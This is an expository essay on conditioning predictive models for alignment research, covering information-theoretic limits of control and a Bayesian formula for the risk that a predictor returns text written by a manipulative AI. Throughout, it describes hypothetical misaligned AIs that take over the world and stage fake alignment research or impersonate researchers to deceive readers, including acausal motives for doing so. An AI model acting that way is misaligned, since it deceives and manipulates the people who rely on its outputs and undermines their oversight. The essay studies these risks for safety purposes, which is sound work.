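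People have to write and check all k answers, and the AI cannot supply an idea that nobody put on the list. If each answer has a one in a million chance of containing a solution to alignment, a list of 1,024 has at most about a 0.1% chance of containing one, which is no better than the chance from picking the best of 1,024 papers. The AI saves people the effort of working out which answer is right, which may be most of the effort when a question has a few plausible answers.

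### Observation and control

A three-bit answer might still give somebody who can use it far more than three bits of optimisation. John Wentworth conjectured that a system can gain at most one extra bit of optimisation by observing one bit of its environment.

Suppose a light is on whenever exactly one of two switches is up. Somebody sets the first switch by flipping a coin, and the system controls the second. If the system can't see the first switch, the chance that the light is on is 1/2 whatever the system does. If it can see the first switch, it can choose whether the light is on, so observing one bit has given it one bit of control.

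Wentworth measured control by giving the system a random goal and asking how much an onlooker could learn about that goal from the outcome. A system that can reliably produce any of eight outcomes on request scores three bits. Under this measure, a counterexample with a password refutes the conjecture. Suppose a 50-bit random password protects a machine. The system submits a guess at the password together with a million-bit message. If the guess is right, the message becomes the outcome, and if it is wrong, the outcome is all zeros. Without the password, the guess is right with probability 1/2^50, so the system has about one-billionth of a bit of control on average. Observing the password's 50 bits raises this to a million bits.

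This seems to contradict a theorem that Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*. Under the theorem, each bit a controller gathers about a system lets it reduce the system's entropy by at most one bit beyond what it could achieve without that information. Entropy is the average improbability of a system's state, measured in bits, so it is zero for a known state and five bits for a random string of five binary digits.

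Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, give the full statement:

entropy removed ≤ most that any blind controller could remove + I(X;C).

A blind controller acts without observing the system. The mutual information I(X;C) is the average number of bits by which knowing the system's initial state X reduces uncertainty about the controller's action C, or vice versa.

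The proof has three steps:

1. Consider only the occasions on which the controller takes one particular action. On those occasions it behaves like a blind controller that always takes this action, starting from a narrower range of states. It therefore removes no more entropy than the best blind controller could.
2. Average over all the actions. The entropy that remains, for somebody who knows which action the controller took, is at least the initial entropy minus I(X;C) minus the blind maximum.
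3. Somebody who does not know the action is at least as uncertain about the final state, so the final entropy cannot be lower than this.

The theorem limits the total reduction in entropy, but a single further observation can remove much more than one bit. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a guide to the theorem, illustrates it with a game. A computer picks a random five-bit string and the player tries to guess it. If the guess is right, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The best blind guess reduces the entropy of the output from 5 bits to 4.94. Seeing one bit of the string reduces it to 4.85, and seeing four reduces it to 2.83, according to the sequel, *Proof Explained*. Seeing the fifth removes the remaining 2.83 bits. This is consistent with the theorem because all five observations together remove only five bits.

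The first term on the right of the theorem is the most entropy a blind controller could remove from any starting distribution, not just the one at hand. *Proof Explained* shows why this matters with a harsher game, in which a wrong guess produces a random string other than 00000. Suppose the computer's string is equally likely to be either of two known strings. A player who sees which one it is wins every time and removes one bit of entropy using one bit of information. A blind player is wrong half the time and raises the entropy by about 2.5 bits, so observation improves the result by about 3.5 bits from this starting point. The theorem still holds, because a blind player who started with a single known string would add no entropy, so the blind maximum is zero.

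The password machine works the same way. Suppose it holds a million random bits, which a correct guess overwrites with the system's message. A system that knows the password can remove a million bits of entropy, while one that guesses blindly removes almost none. But if the password had been one particular known string, a blind system could have entered it and removed the same million bits. The blind maximum therefore includes the machine's power and is a million bits, so the theorem allows a reduction of up to 1,000,050 bits.

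The two results also measure different things. Wentworth's measure counts how many outcomes a system could bring about, depending on its goal. Entropy describes how uncertain the outcome is when the system follows one policy. In the original password example, a system without the password almost always gets all zeros, and a system with it gets the message it chose. Both outcomes are almost certain, so entropy barely distinguishes the two systems, although only the second can choose its outcome.

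### Locks, and hints about a fixed goal

Crediting 50 bits with a million bits of control may seem like cheating when somebody else built the machine. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* examines this and finds no upper limit on what one observed bit can unlock, even in a model world whose laws, like the microscopic laws of physics, never erase information. But the world must already contain something that works like a lock, and the system must know the rules well enough to use it. Written out in full, those rules take more bits than the system gains in control. This is not a strict limit, because regular rules can be compressed into far fewer bits.

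Commenters made the same point. One objected that a 40-bit login for a rich player's account in an online game is worth little to somebody who knows nothing about the game. Another argued that someone who flips a switch with large effects only chooses between two futures, and that whoever built the switch did the rest of the optimisation.

A simpler limit applies to somebody who wants one particular result. Suppose that a hint can take k different values and that following it leads to success with probability s. Somebody without the hint could pick one of the k values at random and follow that instead. The guess matches the true hint with probability 1/k, whatever the true hint is, so this succeeds with probability at least s/k. The hint therefore multiplies the best achievable chance of success by at most k, a gain of at most log2(k) bits. The password obeys this limit, since the chance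 of delivering one chosen message rises from 1/2^50 to 1, a gain of exactly 50 bits.

If researchers' best unaided strategy had a one-in-a-million chance of solving alignment, a reliable three-bit hint about which of eight approaches to pursue would raise that chance to at most eight in a million. But this limit is relative to their best unaided strategy, and they may be doing much worse than that. If they have overlooked a promising approach that they could easily have tried, a short message pointing it out can raise their actual chance of success by far more than a factor of eight.

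## The argument that imitating humans helps mainly when success is already likely

A predictor that could write down what researchers will work out over the next few decades would supply a great deal of information. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* suggests attempting this by simulating a superhuman alignment researcher, a method it likens to Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump. In 2022 John Wentworth argued that methods of this kind, which he calls human mimicry, can safely supply only a few bits. On his account, they work if humanity is already fairly close to solving alignment, and are otherwise useless or dangerous.

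Wentworth ranks imitating humans above all the other simple alignment proposals he has considered. Imitated researchers should do at least as well as the real ones would have, and perhaps better, since a computer can run them faster than real time. An accurate imitation is also about as well-intentioned as the person it imitates. He assumes that training produces a model that imitates people, so his objections apply even to a model that works as intended.

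### A blog post from 2050

The ideal version of the method would copy researchers' minds into a computer and let them work undisturbed for a long time. What people usually propose is much cheaper. They would train a model to predict research and then prompt it for, say, a post by Wentworth dated 2050. Wentworth thinks the two are radically different, because a model that predicts his 2050 post also has to predict the world in which somebody writes it. His argument runs as follows:

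1. The post is useful only if it contains ideas that nobody has had yet, so the model must generalise far beyond its training data.
2. A model that generalises this well can also work out what is likely to happen to the world before 2050.
3. If a misaligned AI will probably take over by then, the likeliest source of a 2050 post under Wentworth's name is that AI, pretending to be him.
4. The AI would presumably write whatever influences readers in ways that help bring about its takeover.
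5. The less likely humanity is to avoid a takeover, the more likely the user is to be reading the AI's work.

Wentworth jokes that the first premise might fail because he could become an old researcher who repeats himself for decades. The model would then have little generalising to do, but nobody would need the post. A useful model has to generalise enough to produce new research, but not so much that it predicts the takeover. He does not know whether that range is wide enough to be useful.

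Wentworth's two numerical examples are a 1 in 32 chance of survival, which leaves humanity needing 5 bits of optimisation, and a chance of about 1 in a million, which leaves it needing 20. If an AI would keep publishing under Wentworth's name in every world it took over, it would have written 31 of every 32 predicted posts from 2050 at a 1 in 32 chance of survival, but only one in ten at a 90% chance. The prompt contains only a name and a date, neither of which is improbable, so the danger comes entirely from what the predictor already expects of 2050. Conditioning on an improbable success adds another danger, because a manipulative AI may be better than people at producing the evidence of success.

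One commenter accepted the logic but thought nobody could justify being as certain of failure as the 1-in-a-million example requires. Wentworth replied that the predictor's certainty matters, not ours. A model that can predict research decades ahead can probably also predict with confidence whether AI will take over.

This reply implies that users should take little comfort in their own uncertainty. Suppose they think there is a one-third chance that alignment is easy and humanity has a 90% chance of success, and a two-thirds chance that it is hard and the chance of success is one in a million. Their overall estimate is 30%, which puts success less than two bits away. But if the predictor has enough information to determine which case holds, its estimate will put success either 0.15 bits away or about 20 bits away. If the method works perfectly in the easy case and fails in the hard one,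 it raises the overall chance of success only from 30% to 33%.

Hubinger and colleagues similarly warn that users might condition on a nuclear war because they find one fairly plausible, while a model that predicts international politics better than they do assigns it an extremely low probability. When the condition concerns the future, they think users could check the model's probability for it first. This is much harder when the condition describes an alternative version of the present.

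### Safe only where success was already likely

The same paper reaches Wentworth's conclusion with a different example, in which a user conditions the model on a full solution to alignment appearing one year from now. People are very unlikely to solve alignment that soon, so the model may assign more probability to a deceptive AI having published the "solution" to manipulate whoever is querying the model. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to asking for an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 such a game would have come from exceptional human players, but by 2022 it would almost certainly have come from a program. As AI improves, a model asked for outstanding work becomes more likely to predict what an AI would produce.

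For this to matter, the predictor only has to understand that a malign superintelligence could exist. It need not be superintelligent itself or have seen a malign superintelligence in its training data. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a human alignment researcher who tries as hard as possible to write what a malign superintelligence would write. Trusting that person would be unwise, even though they have only human abilities. Still, a human-level imitation of a superhuman manipulator is presumably less dangerous than the real thing, and the paper is deliberately cautious when it assumes for its analysis that reading such an output is always fatal.

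They conclude that "we're only safe if we were already going to be safe", because predicting the future is safe only if misaligned AIs are unlikely to exist in it. Unless someone finds a way around this, they say, conditioning a predictor does not lower the overall risk from AI.

Suppose humanity has a 25% chance of avoiding an AI takeover, and a user prompts the predictor for a document from a date after the outcome is settled. Three-quarters of the predicted documents would come from the AI that took over and would be fatal to read. Even if every other document guaranteed success, the user would succeed only 25% of the time, the same as without the predictor, so the method would gain no bits of optimisation. If the human documents only sometimes led to success, the user would do better without the predictor.

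This result depends on the date of the research the user requests. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a manipulative AI will be writing the documents one year from now, and that a year of human research would raise the chance of success from 25% to 30%. Asking for next year's research would then raise the chance of success from 25% to 98% × 30% = 29.4%, a modest gain of about 0.23 bits. If the chance of success started at 1 in a million, the same gain would raise it to about 1.2 in a million.

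Wentworth's practical advice fits this calculation. If models reached human level next month and nobody could delay their release, he thinks the person using them should certainly prompt for alignment research from the future. That person should start with research dated not very far ahead and read it before going further, since it may contain warnings or a better plan. He does not expect this to work, but he knows of no better option.

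One commenter pointed out that the model's output would affect the future it predicts, which neither calculation allows for. The commenter argued that if the model doubles the chance of success, the only self-consistent prediction is success. But certain failure is also self-consistent, because a probability that equals twice itself, capped at 1, can be either 0 or 1. Wentworth replied that he had deliberately left this subject out because it complicates many proposals in different ways.

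### Asking for a world without a takeover

Simulated researchers in a protected environment would not have the 2050 problem, because no AI takes over their world. Wentworth denies that a prompt can make the predictor describe such a world. Given a prompt, the model predicts which text follows in the world it learned about, but the user wants text from a different world.

A commenter objected that the training data already contains plenty of fiction set in other worlds, and that larger models and better prompts should make such requests easier. Wentworth replied that people in our world wrote all that fiction, so it shows what they imagine someone in a safer world would write, which may differ from what that person would really write. If our world is heading for a takeover, the model has never seen text from a world that isn't, so it can't have learned the difference. He allowed one exception,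 a prompt containing a program that simulates researchers in a safe environment, but writing that program would require already knowing how to simulate them.

His reply is convincing only if the predictor assigns nearly all its probability to one kind of world. A predictor that assigns a 30% chance to strict AI regulation can treat a news report of new laws as evidence that the regulation happened, then predict what researchers would do with the extra time. A predictor that assigns it a 1 in a million chance is more likely to treat the report as fiction. The dispute about prompts therefore depends on how likely success was by default.

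Another option is to change the model's internals so that it acts as if no takeover will occur. Researchers had some early success with such changes by 2022, although Wentworth doubted that they could yet make one this complicated. He also argued that even a successful change would do little for a user who needed 20 bits. If the chance of avoiding a takeover is 1 in a million, the worlds that avoid one probably do so for very strange reasons, such as a nuclear war that destroys humanity, an asteroid strike, or aliens who step in because they decide our AI threatens the rest of the galaxy. Hardly any of these worlds contain researchers working in peace and writing blog posts.

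The effect depends heavily on the number of bits. Suppose the strange routes together have a probability of 9 in 10 million. If the total chance of avoiding a takeover is 1 in a million, these routes account for 90% of the worlds that avoid one. If the total chance is 1 in 32, they account for only about 1 in 35,000, and in nearly all the others people succeeded in a more ordinary way. A user can therefore ask for a world without a takeover and leave the details to the model when few bits are needed, but has to specify the details when many are.

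Some of the strange routes to avoiding a takeover may be more likely than Wentworth's example allows. Hubinger and colleagues regard nuclear war as not that unlikely, and a war that permanently ended AI development would also prevent a takeover. If the predictor gave such a war a 1 in 1,000 chance, the chance of avoiding a takeover could not be as low as 1 in a million. The chance of a good alignment paper could still be that low. A user who wants the paper has to ask for the research itself, because most worlds that avoid a takeover would not contain it.

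### Improbable weather and ten heads

Wentworth also claims that the number of bits needed directly measures how far the model must generalise beyond familiar cases. Since any real model's ability to generalise has limits, this would limit how many bits it could supply even if no AI were trying to manipulate anyone. The claim started a dispute in the comments about what he was counting.

One commenter wanted to separate how much optimisation a user asks the model for from how improbable a world the user describes. The example was a list of daily weather, such as rain on 14 August, sun on the 15th and rain on the 16th. If each day is equally likely to be wet or dry, independently of the others, a 30-day list has a probability of about 1 in a billion. But every 30-day record is equally improbable, and the model was trained on many of them, so the list requires hardly any generalising even though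 it takes 30 bits to specify.

The commenter then suggested using such lists to describe weather, plausible in each place, that kept voters at home in key districts, so that the winning politicians favoured very strict regulation of AI. This might make a manipulative AI less likely in the predicted world without requiring anything extraordinary of the model. The commenter recognised the risk that the model would treat the pattern as evidence that an AI was controlling the weather. On this view, a condition helps if it lowers the probability of a hostile AI faster than it lowers the probability of the predicted world as a whole.

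Another comment argued that intelligent agents make this kind of calculation unreliable. In its example, a visitor finds ten coins on a table, all showing heads. Ten heads by chance would be a ten-bit coincidence, but the obvious explanation is that somebody arranged the coins.

A particular irregular sequence of ten heads and tails is exactly as improbable by chance as ten heads, but it isn't evidence that somebody arranged the coins. Suppose that somebody arranges the coins in 1 room in 100, choosing all heads half the time and otherwise picking any other sequence at random. Ten heads then raise the probability that the coins were arranged from 1% to about 84%, while a particular irregular sequence lowers it to about 0.5%.

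One participant then suggested that they had both misread Wentworth, and that "optimization pressure" was only a measure, in bits, of how much the world has to change. The other replied that Wentworth did not always use the phrase that way, and quoted his sentence about generalising. The complaint is fair, because a 1 in 32 chance of survival describes humanity's situation and does not by itself determine how unfamiliar a given prompt is to the model. For example, the weather list is familiar despite having many bits, and the request for a 2050 post is very unfamiliar even though it contains no improbable condition.

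The argument about manipulation requires the condition to be improbable by ordinary means and considerably more probable if a manipulative AI is at work, as with the ten heads. It does not depend on the claim about generalising. Humanity's chance of success matters when the user conditions on success, or on evidence that would rarely appear without it. The separate worry that the model will produce poor research does depend on how unfamiliar the request is. In alignment, improbability and unfamiliarity often go together, since a solution that nobody is close to finding is both improbable and unlike anything in the training data.

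A user could ask for something more modest than a solution to alignment. Some commenters preferred to have the model imitate today's leading researchers, thousands at a time, quickly producing ideas, criticising them, and passing the promising ones to people. Humanity might need 20 bits of optimisation to succeed, but a day's ordinary work by a living researcher is not improbable. Wentworth's argument has much less force against this version, which mainly supplies more labour. The extra labour would help a great deal if alignment is short of competent researchers, and much less if the solution depends on an idea that such researchers are very unlikely to have.

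## How an improbable request raises the chance of a manipulated answer

Asking a predictor for an improbable breakthrough may greatly raise the probability it assigns to a manipulative AI having produced the answer, while asking for a day's ordinary research raises it little. Jermyn's follow-up post, *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions*, lists this danger separately from the danger of asking about a distant date. Asking about a nearer date leaves less time for an AI takeover, but an AI that already exists could still be the most likely explanation for the breakthrough. That depends on how improbable the breakthrough is and how likely such an AI was before the request. james.lucassen and evhub give a formula that connects the two.

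### The formula

Before any condition, the predictor gives a natural world the probability n and a world with a manipulative AI the probability 1 − n. In a natural world, the condition comes about with the default probability c. In a manipulated world it comes about with a probability close to 1, because the AI arranges it. Bayes' rule then gives

P(natural given the condition) = nc / (nc + 1 − n).

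Suppose there are 800 equally likely worlds and n is 0.99, so 792 are natural and 8 contain a manipulative AI. The user conditions on a paper that appears in one in eight natural worlds, or 99 of them, and in all 8 worlds with a manipulative AI. The predictor keeps these 107 worlds and discards the rest. This raises the chance of a manipulated answer from 1% to 8/107, or about 7.5%, because all 693 discarded worlds are natural.

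In odds form, the rule is simpler still:

odds of a natural world after the condition = n/(1 − n) × c.

At n = 0.99, the odds start at 99 to 1 in favour of the natural world, and each bit the user requests halves them. In log-odds, they start at 6.63 bits and fall by one bit for every bit requested. The calculation is the same as for the jar with one two-headed coin, with the manipulative AI in place of that coin.

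A commenter on *Conditioning Generative Models* raised this worry before the formula existed, using the example of a user who conditions on a world in which nobody runs simulations. Jermyn had suggested that such a world might have a powerful religion that distrusts computers. The commenter thought it more likely that a deceptive AI had taken over a couple of years earlier and was making the world behave oddly in the hope of being simulated. Jermyn asked why that was more likely than people happening to do something strange.

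A manipulative AI is the more likely explanation if 1 − n is larger than nc. If the chance of a manipulative AI is 1% and the chance of the religion is 1 in 20, the religion is about five times as likely an explanation as the AI. If the chance of the religion is 1 in 1,000, the AI is about ten times as likely. The commenter could therefore be right about some strange conditions but not others.

### What the formula assumes

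The formula needs the idealised predictor described earlier, which aims only at accurate predictions. Researchers are still trying to build something like it: Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose training a predictor with no stake in what its predictions bring about, though it would still model other agents' deception. In addition, james.lucassen and evhub make five assumptions about manipulative AI:

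1. The user's own world is natural. If a manipulative AI already controls it, the user has lost whatever the predictor writes, so n and c are both probabilities given that the real world is natural.
2. The predictor gives some probability to a manipulative AI already existing in the world it predicts.
3. That AI knows that people run such predictions, and it wants influence in their world.
4. It can foresee what the user will condition on, and it can make events match almost without fail.
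5. It knows which part of its world the user will read, and what it puts there manipulates the reader so effectively that the user loses at once.

The first assumption means that n can differ from the user's confidence that no such AI exists. A user may be unsure whether some laboratory has secretly lost control of a system. If none has, a predictor with a lot of information about the real world might detect this, and n would then be close to 1 for a predicted world much like ours.

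The third assumption probably looks the strangest, because an AI that has taken over its world has no obvious reason to stage good alignment research there. james.lucassen and evhub mention three reasons it might.

The AI may believe that it is in a simulation, however realistic its surroundings. If somebody outside will read a paper from its world and act on it, the AI can affect the outside world by writing that paper.

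It may also practise evidential cooperation in large worlds, which means treating its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose in places it cannot reach. If it helps those agents spread their influence, it expects that they are helping to spread its own.

The remaining reason comes from a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor of people's choices tosses a coin. On tails it asks you for a small sum, and on heads it pays you a large one, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. People who would pay do better on average, although once the coin lands tails they have nothing left to gain by paying. An AI that accepts this reasoning might stage research in the world it controls to influence worlds where it never came to exist, since people there might predict its world and copy the research.

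Such an AI could need very little of its resources to fool us. james.lucassen and evhub imagine one that controls whole galaxies and has humans do fake alignment research for a thousand years. If this uses a millionth of the AI's resources, it is worth doing for any better than one in a million chance of doubling those resources with gains elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues accept that many malign superintelligences would not care about fooling us. They think the danger exists as long as some would and the predictor takes this into account. The quantity 1 − n should therefore count only the AIs that would try to fool us, which may be a small share of all the hostile AIs one can imagine.

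The formula gives the probability of a natural world, which is the chance that the answer is not manipulated. If a natural answer solves the user's problem, this is also the chance that the query succeeds. james.lucassen and evhub offer that assumption only as a hope.

### A natural prior of 99%

The results for n = 0.99 are as follows. The bits gained compare the chance of success after the query with the default chance.

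| Bits asked for | Default chance of success | Chance of a manipulated answer | Chance of success with the query | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% | 98% | 0.97 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 7% | 93% | 2.89 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 24% | 76% | 4.60 |
| 6.6 | 1.0% | 50% | 50% | 5.63 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 91% | 8.8% | 6.50 |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 99.99% | 0.009% | 6.63 |

The first bit of optimisation adds about one percentage point to the chance of manipulation, while the sixth adds about fifteen. Because the early bits add so little risk, james.lucassen and evhub describe the risk of a manipulated answer almost as a new resource. Nobody was running such queries when they wrote, so this risk was close to zero, and a user could accept a little of it to reduce a much larger one. The larger risks they have in mind are that powerful AI could arrive before anyone has a working alignment method, and that an attempt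 to build a safe AI first could go wrong.

Suppose researchers have a 60% chance of running out of time and face no other risk, so they succeed 40% of the time. A three-bit query for useful intermediate results halves their chance of running out of time but adds a 7.5% risk of manipulation. Their chance of success becomes 0.7 × 0.925, or about 65%. If the same results took a ten-bit query, their chance of success would be about 6%, far below the 40% they would have without the predictor.

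### How many bits are safe

The number of bits a user can safely ask for depends on how much risk of manipulation the user will accept. If the tolerance is t, the odds of a natural world have to stay at or above (1 − t)/t, so

safe limit = log2(n/(1 − n)) − log2((1 − t)/t).

A 5% tolerance requires odds of at least 19 to 1. At n = 0.99 the odds start at 99 to 1, so the user can divide them by 5.2 at most, which is 2.4 bits. A user this cautious can therefore ask only for things that had at least about a 19% chance of happening anyway.

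A user who will accept even odds of a manipulated answer can ask for 6.6 bits, because at that point a natural answer is no longer more likely than a manipulated one. Hubinger and colleagues reach practically the same limit without the formula. Their baseline is the probability that the predictor assigns to a malign superintelligence already existing, and they conclude that conditioning on anything less probable should be expected to return that superintelligence's output. Conditioning on events that would slow AI development can make a future takeover less likely, but it does not remove the baseline, because an AI that already exists could have staged those events.

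Someone with poor alternatives might rationally accept worse than even odds. Suppose that a rival plan has a 10% chance of success, which is odds of 1 to 9. The query is better as long as the odds of a natural world are above 1 to 9. Since those odds are 99 × c, the default chance c can be as low as 1 in 891, which is 9.8 bits away. The general rule in james.lucassen and evhub's post is never to condition on an event whose probability is below

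(odds of a manipulative AI) × (odds that another strategy succeeds).

Here that is 1/99 × 1/9. Their explanation mistakenly describes the odds of manipulation as falling below the odds of the rival's success, whereas conditioning raises the odds of manipulation. The rule is still correct, as one can check by comparing the odds of a natural world with the odds of the rival's success.

They do not expect a sensible user to approach this limit. At 9.8 bits, nine-tenths of the user's possible futures end in an unforeseen loss, and guaranteed success in the remaining tenth is only enough to match the rival plan. Working so close to the limit would also require extraordinary confidence in the estimates of n and c.

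The limits change considerably with the natural prior:

| Natural prior | Limit for a 5% tolerance | Limit for even odds | Limit against a rival plan with a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | none | 3.2 bits | 6.3 bits |
| 0.99 | 2.4 bits | 6.6 bits | 9.8 bits |
| 0.999 | 5.7 bits | 10.0 bits | 13.1 bits |
| 0.9999 | 9.0 bits | 13.3 bits | 16.5 bits |
| 0.999999 | 15.7 bits | 19.9 bits | 23.1 bits |

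With a prior of 0.9, an answer has a 10% chance of being manipulated before the user sets any condition, which already exceeds the tolerance. Making a manipulative AI ten times less likely adds about 3.3 bits to every limit. A user who wants 20 bits at even odds needs a predictor that puts the probability of a manipulative AI below one in a million.

### The most that one query can gain

It follows from the formula that a single query gains a limited number of bits, however many the user asks for. Dividing the chance of success after the query by the default chance c gives

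s/c = n / (nc + 1 − n).

The denominator is always larger than 1 − n, so the ratio is always smaller than n/(1 − n), and

bits gained < log2(n/(1 − n)).

At n = 0.99 this ceiling is 6.63 bits, the same as the limit for even odds. A query can therefore multiply the chance of success by at most 99. A perfect judge picking the best of 99 papers that people had written independently would have the same ceiling.

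The ceiling exists because making the request stricter does not rule out the manipulated worlds. Once they make up most of the worlds that meet the condition, halving c halves the natural worlds that meet it but leaves the total nearly unchanged. The chance of success then halves too, so its ratio to c stays the same and the extra bit adds no improvement.

At a default chance of 1 in 1,024, the query raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 8.8%. This is a 90-fold improvement, but the user still loses to a manipulator 91% of the time. Getting from 1 in 1,024 to an even chance would take nine bits, and a query with this prior cannot gain that many.

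Whether the query is worth making depends on what happens if the user fails without the predictor. If humanity gets one attempt and any failure is fatal, an 8.8% chance of success is better than 0.1%. But if failure without the predictor only means that no good paper appears this year, the user still has other years and other plans, and making the query would trade them for a 91% chance of disaster.

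In Wentworth's five-bit example, the query raises the chance of success from 3% to 76%, gaining nearly all the missing bits. In his 20-bit example, it raises the chance from about 1 in a million to about 1 in 10,000. This agrees with his view that such methods help mainly when success was already close, although with a natural prior of 0.99, a default chance of a few percent can be close enough.

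Asking for less makes the answer safer but does not remove the ceiling on improvement. Suppose a good paper is ten bits away, and the user sets a three-bit condition that every good paper would meet, such as publication by a serious research group. The chance of manipulation is then 7.5% instead of 91%. But most natural papers that meet the condition are no use, so the chance of getting a good one is only 0.7%, a gain of 2.9 bits (see the table's row for three bits). The weaker request is worse for a user with a single attempt, but much better for one who can discard a mediocre paper and try again.

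The same calculation applies to honest mistakes. A commenter on *Conditioning Generative Models* pointed out that a company could announce that it has solved alignment and be wrong. Mistaken announcements make the condition more probable in natural worlds, and so weaker evidence of manipulation, but they also make an unmanipulated answer less likely to be good.

Specifying more than one needs raises the chance of manipulation without improving the result. If a result takes three bits of optimisation and the user also specifies a laboratory, a month and a method that together take five more, the chance of manipulation rises from 7.5% to 72%. james.lucassen and evhub advise planners to think through specific mechanisms when they estimate probabilities, but to condition on the broadest event that would be enough.

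### Simulating a plan or carrying it out

Instead of asking the predictor what would happen if a plan had succeeded, the user could just carry the plan out. Carrying it out succeeds with probability c. Simulating it, which here means conditioning on its success and copying the result, succeeds with the probability in the formula. Simulating is better when

nc / (nc + 1 − n) > c.

Dividing both sides by c and multiplying by the denominator gives n > nc + 1 − n, which rearranges to

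c < 2 − 1/n.

At n = 0.99 the threshold is about 0.99, so simulating is better unless the plan is almost certain to work. At n = 0.75 the threshold is 2/3, and at n = 0.6 it is 1/3. At n = 0.5 it is zero, so simulating is never better. The ceiling on bits gained is also zero at that prior.

Simulating a plan is therefore better than carrying it out when the plan is poor, but worse when it is good. With a natural prior (n) of 0.75, a plan that works 10% of the time in reality succeeds 23% of the time when simulated, but one that works 90% of the time succeeds only 73% of the time. In 2022, james.lucassen and evhub guessed that the natural prior was high and the available plans were poor, which favoured simulating. They made an exception for cases where users had to train on data so recent that the natural prior fell below 0.5.

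The comparison treats a failed plan and a manipulated answer as equally bad, which is fair only for plans whose failure is fatal. It also uses the same c for carrying out a plan and for simulating it. A user who carries out a plan makes certain that it is tried, but a predictor's estimate that the plan succeeds must include the chance that anybody tries it. Suppose a plan has a 10% chance of working if tried, and the predictor gives only a 1 in 100 chance that anybody would try it. The default chance of success is then 1 in 1,000. At n = 0.99, simulating the plan succeeds 9% of the time, slightly less often than carrying it out. If the chance of somebody trying it were 1 in 10, simulating it would succeed about half the time.

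A user cannot personally carry out some plans, such as a worldwide ban on AI research, but can ask the predictor what researchers would have written under such a ban.

### If the AI cannot match the condition

The assumption that a manipulative AI meets the condition with a probability near 1 has a large effect on these results. Rereading the post, Jermyn commented that he was struck by how much depended on it. If the AI has to guess what users will condition on, it may guess wrong. Let r be the probability that a world with a manipulative AI meets the condition. The formula becomes

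P(natural given the condition) = nc / (nc + (1 − n)r).

The odds of a natural world are now n/(1 − n) × c/r. Every limit above and the ceiling on the bits gained therefore rise by log2(1/r) bits. If the AI succeeds one time in eight, the user can ask for three more bits at the same risk, which raises the limit for a 5% tolerance from 2.4 bits to 5.4. Hubinger and colleagues likewise say in a footnote that the lowest safe probability for a condition falls in proportion to the AI's chance of matching it.

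If r equals c, the chance of manipulation stays at 1 − n however improbable the condition is. If r is smaller than c, the condition lowers that chance.

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of conditioning on a true random number generator having produced a particular value, which no AI could arrange. A ten-bit number would then be equally improbable in manipulated and natural worlds. In practice, the predictor might assign some probability to an AI having hacked the generator or tricked people into trusting a false one. If that probability is 1% in manipulated worlds, r is about 0.011. At n = 0.99, the chance of a manipulated answer is then about 10%, compared with 91% when the AI can always match a ten-bit condition.

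A low r is harder to defend when the condition is a good alignment paper with respected endorsements. An AI that hopes to be simulated only has to produce the kind of thing users are likely to want, not guess the exact wording of the prompt, and such a paper is an obvious candidate. Jermyn suggested making the AI's guess harder by choosing at random among several useful conditions, though james.lucassen doubted that this would gain anything.

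Hubinger and colleagues also discuss a rival explanation that r does little to weaken. The predictor may believe that its data comes from a simulation whose operators can change anything in it, including the output of a random number generator. A lucky number would be suspicious in such a world because the operators could easily arrange it. The formula above omits this possibility because james.lucassen and evhub stipulate that their predictor ignores it. If it cannot be ignored, its probability must be added to that of a manipulative AI. If each has a probability of 1%, n falls to 0.98 and the limit for even odds falls from 6.6 bits to 5.6.

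### The predictor's probabilities

The risk of manipulation depends on the predictor's values of n and c, not the user's. The same is true in the example of a nuclear war that users find plausible but to which the model assigns a low probability. Suppose a user believes that a condition has a default chance of 1 in 8 and therefore expects a 7.5% risk of manipulation. If the predictor assigns the condition a default chance of 1 in 1,000, the risk is 91%.

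A disagreement about n matters just as much. If the predictor's natural prior is 0.9 where the user assumed 0.99, the same three-bit request carries a 47% risk of a manipulated answer. Hubinger and colleagues warn that by the time anyone has built such a powerful predictor, the probability that a superintelligence already exists could be quite high. Uncertainty about what other AI labs are doing might be enough to raise that probability.

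A user who does not know the predictor's prior, n, should average the risks of manipulation under each possible prior, rather than the limits on how many bits to request. Suppose that n is equally likely to be 0.9999 or 0.9, and the user asks for five bits. The risk of manipulation is 0.3% in the first case and 78% in the second, which averages to 39%. The number of bits at which manipulation reaches even odds averages 8.2 across the two cases, so judging by that average would make a five-bit request seem safe. Nearly all the risk comes from the case in which the prior is low, so ruling that case out would reduce the risk far more than raising the high prior further.

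A request could also be less strange given the predictor's beliefs than it appears to the user. Hubinger and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a model asked for extraordinarily good alignment research in the present might infer that unspecified parts of the world are different too. It might predict a world in which alignment research is further along, where such a paper would be much less surprising. This would limit how improbable the condition is, and therefore how weird the predictions become.

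Suppose the predictor gives a 1 in 10 chance that the field is much further along than the public record shows, and suppose a solution would have an even chance of appearing if it is. The default chance of a solution is then at least 1 in 20, or 4.3 bits, even if it looks like one in a million judging by the public record alone. With n = 0.99, the risk of manipulation is at most 17%. If the chance of hidden progress is only 1 in 1,000, the default chance could be as low as 1 in 2,000, and the risk of manipulation could be as high as 95%.

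For a predictor that strictly follows the probability calculus, this is a point about estimating c, which already includes every natural way of meeting the condition. A trained model might instead treat the prompt as an instruction to describe a world where the field had advanced, without weighing how likely that world was. The condition would then no longer be evidence of a hidden AI, and the formula would overstate the danger. Hubinger and colleagues raise this only as a possibility. Whether it happens depends on how a model generalises from its training to requests unlike anything in its data.

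## Long simulations, repeated queries and divided requests

The natural prior, n, describes the predicted world when the prediction begins. A prediction that covers several years adds the risk from Wentworth's 2050 example, that a misaligned AI arises later and writes what the user reads. james.lucassen and evhub expect that if a user set very weak conditions and asked for a thousand years of history, the predicted world would probably fail to solve alignment, and the user would read an AI's work. Asking for ten years of history might be fine.

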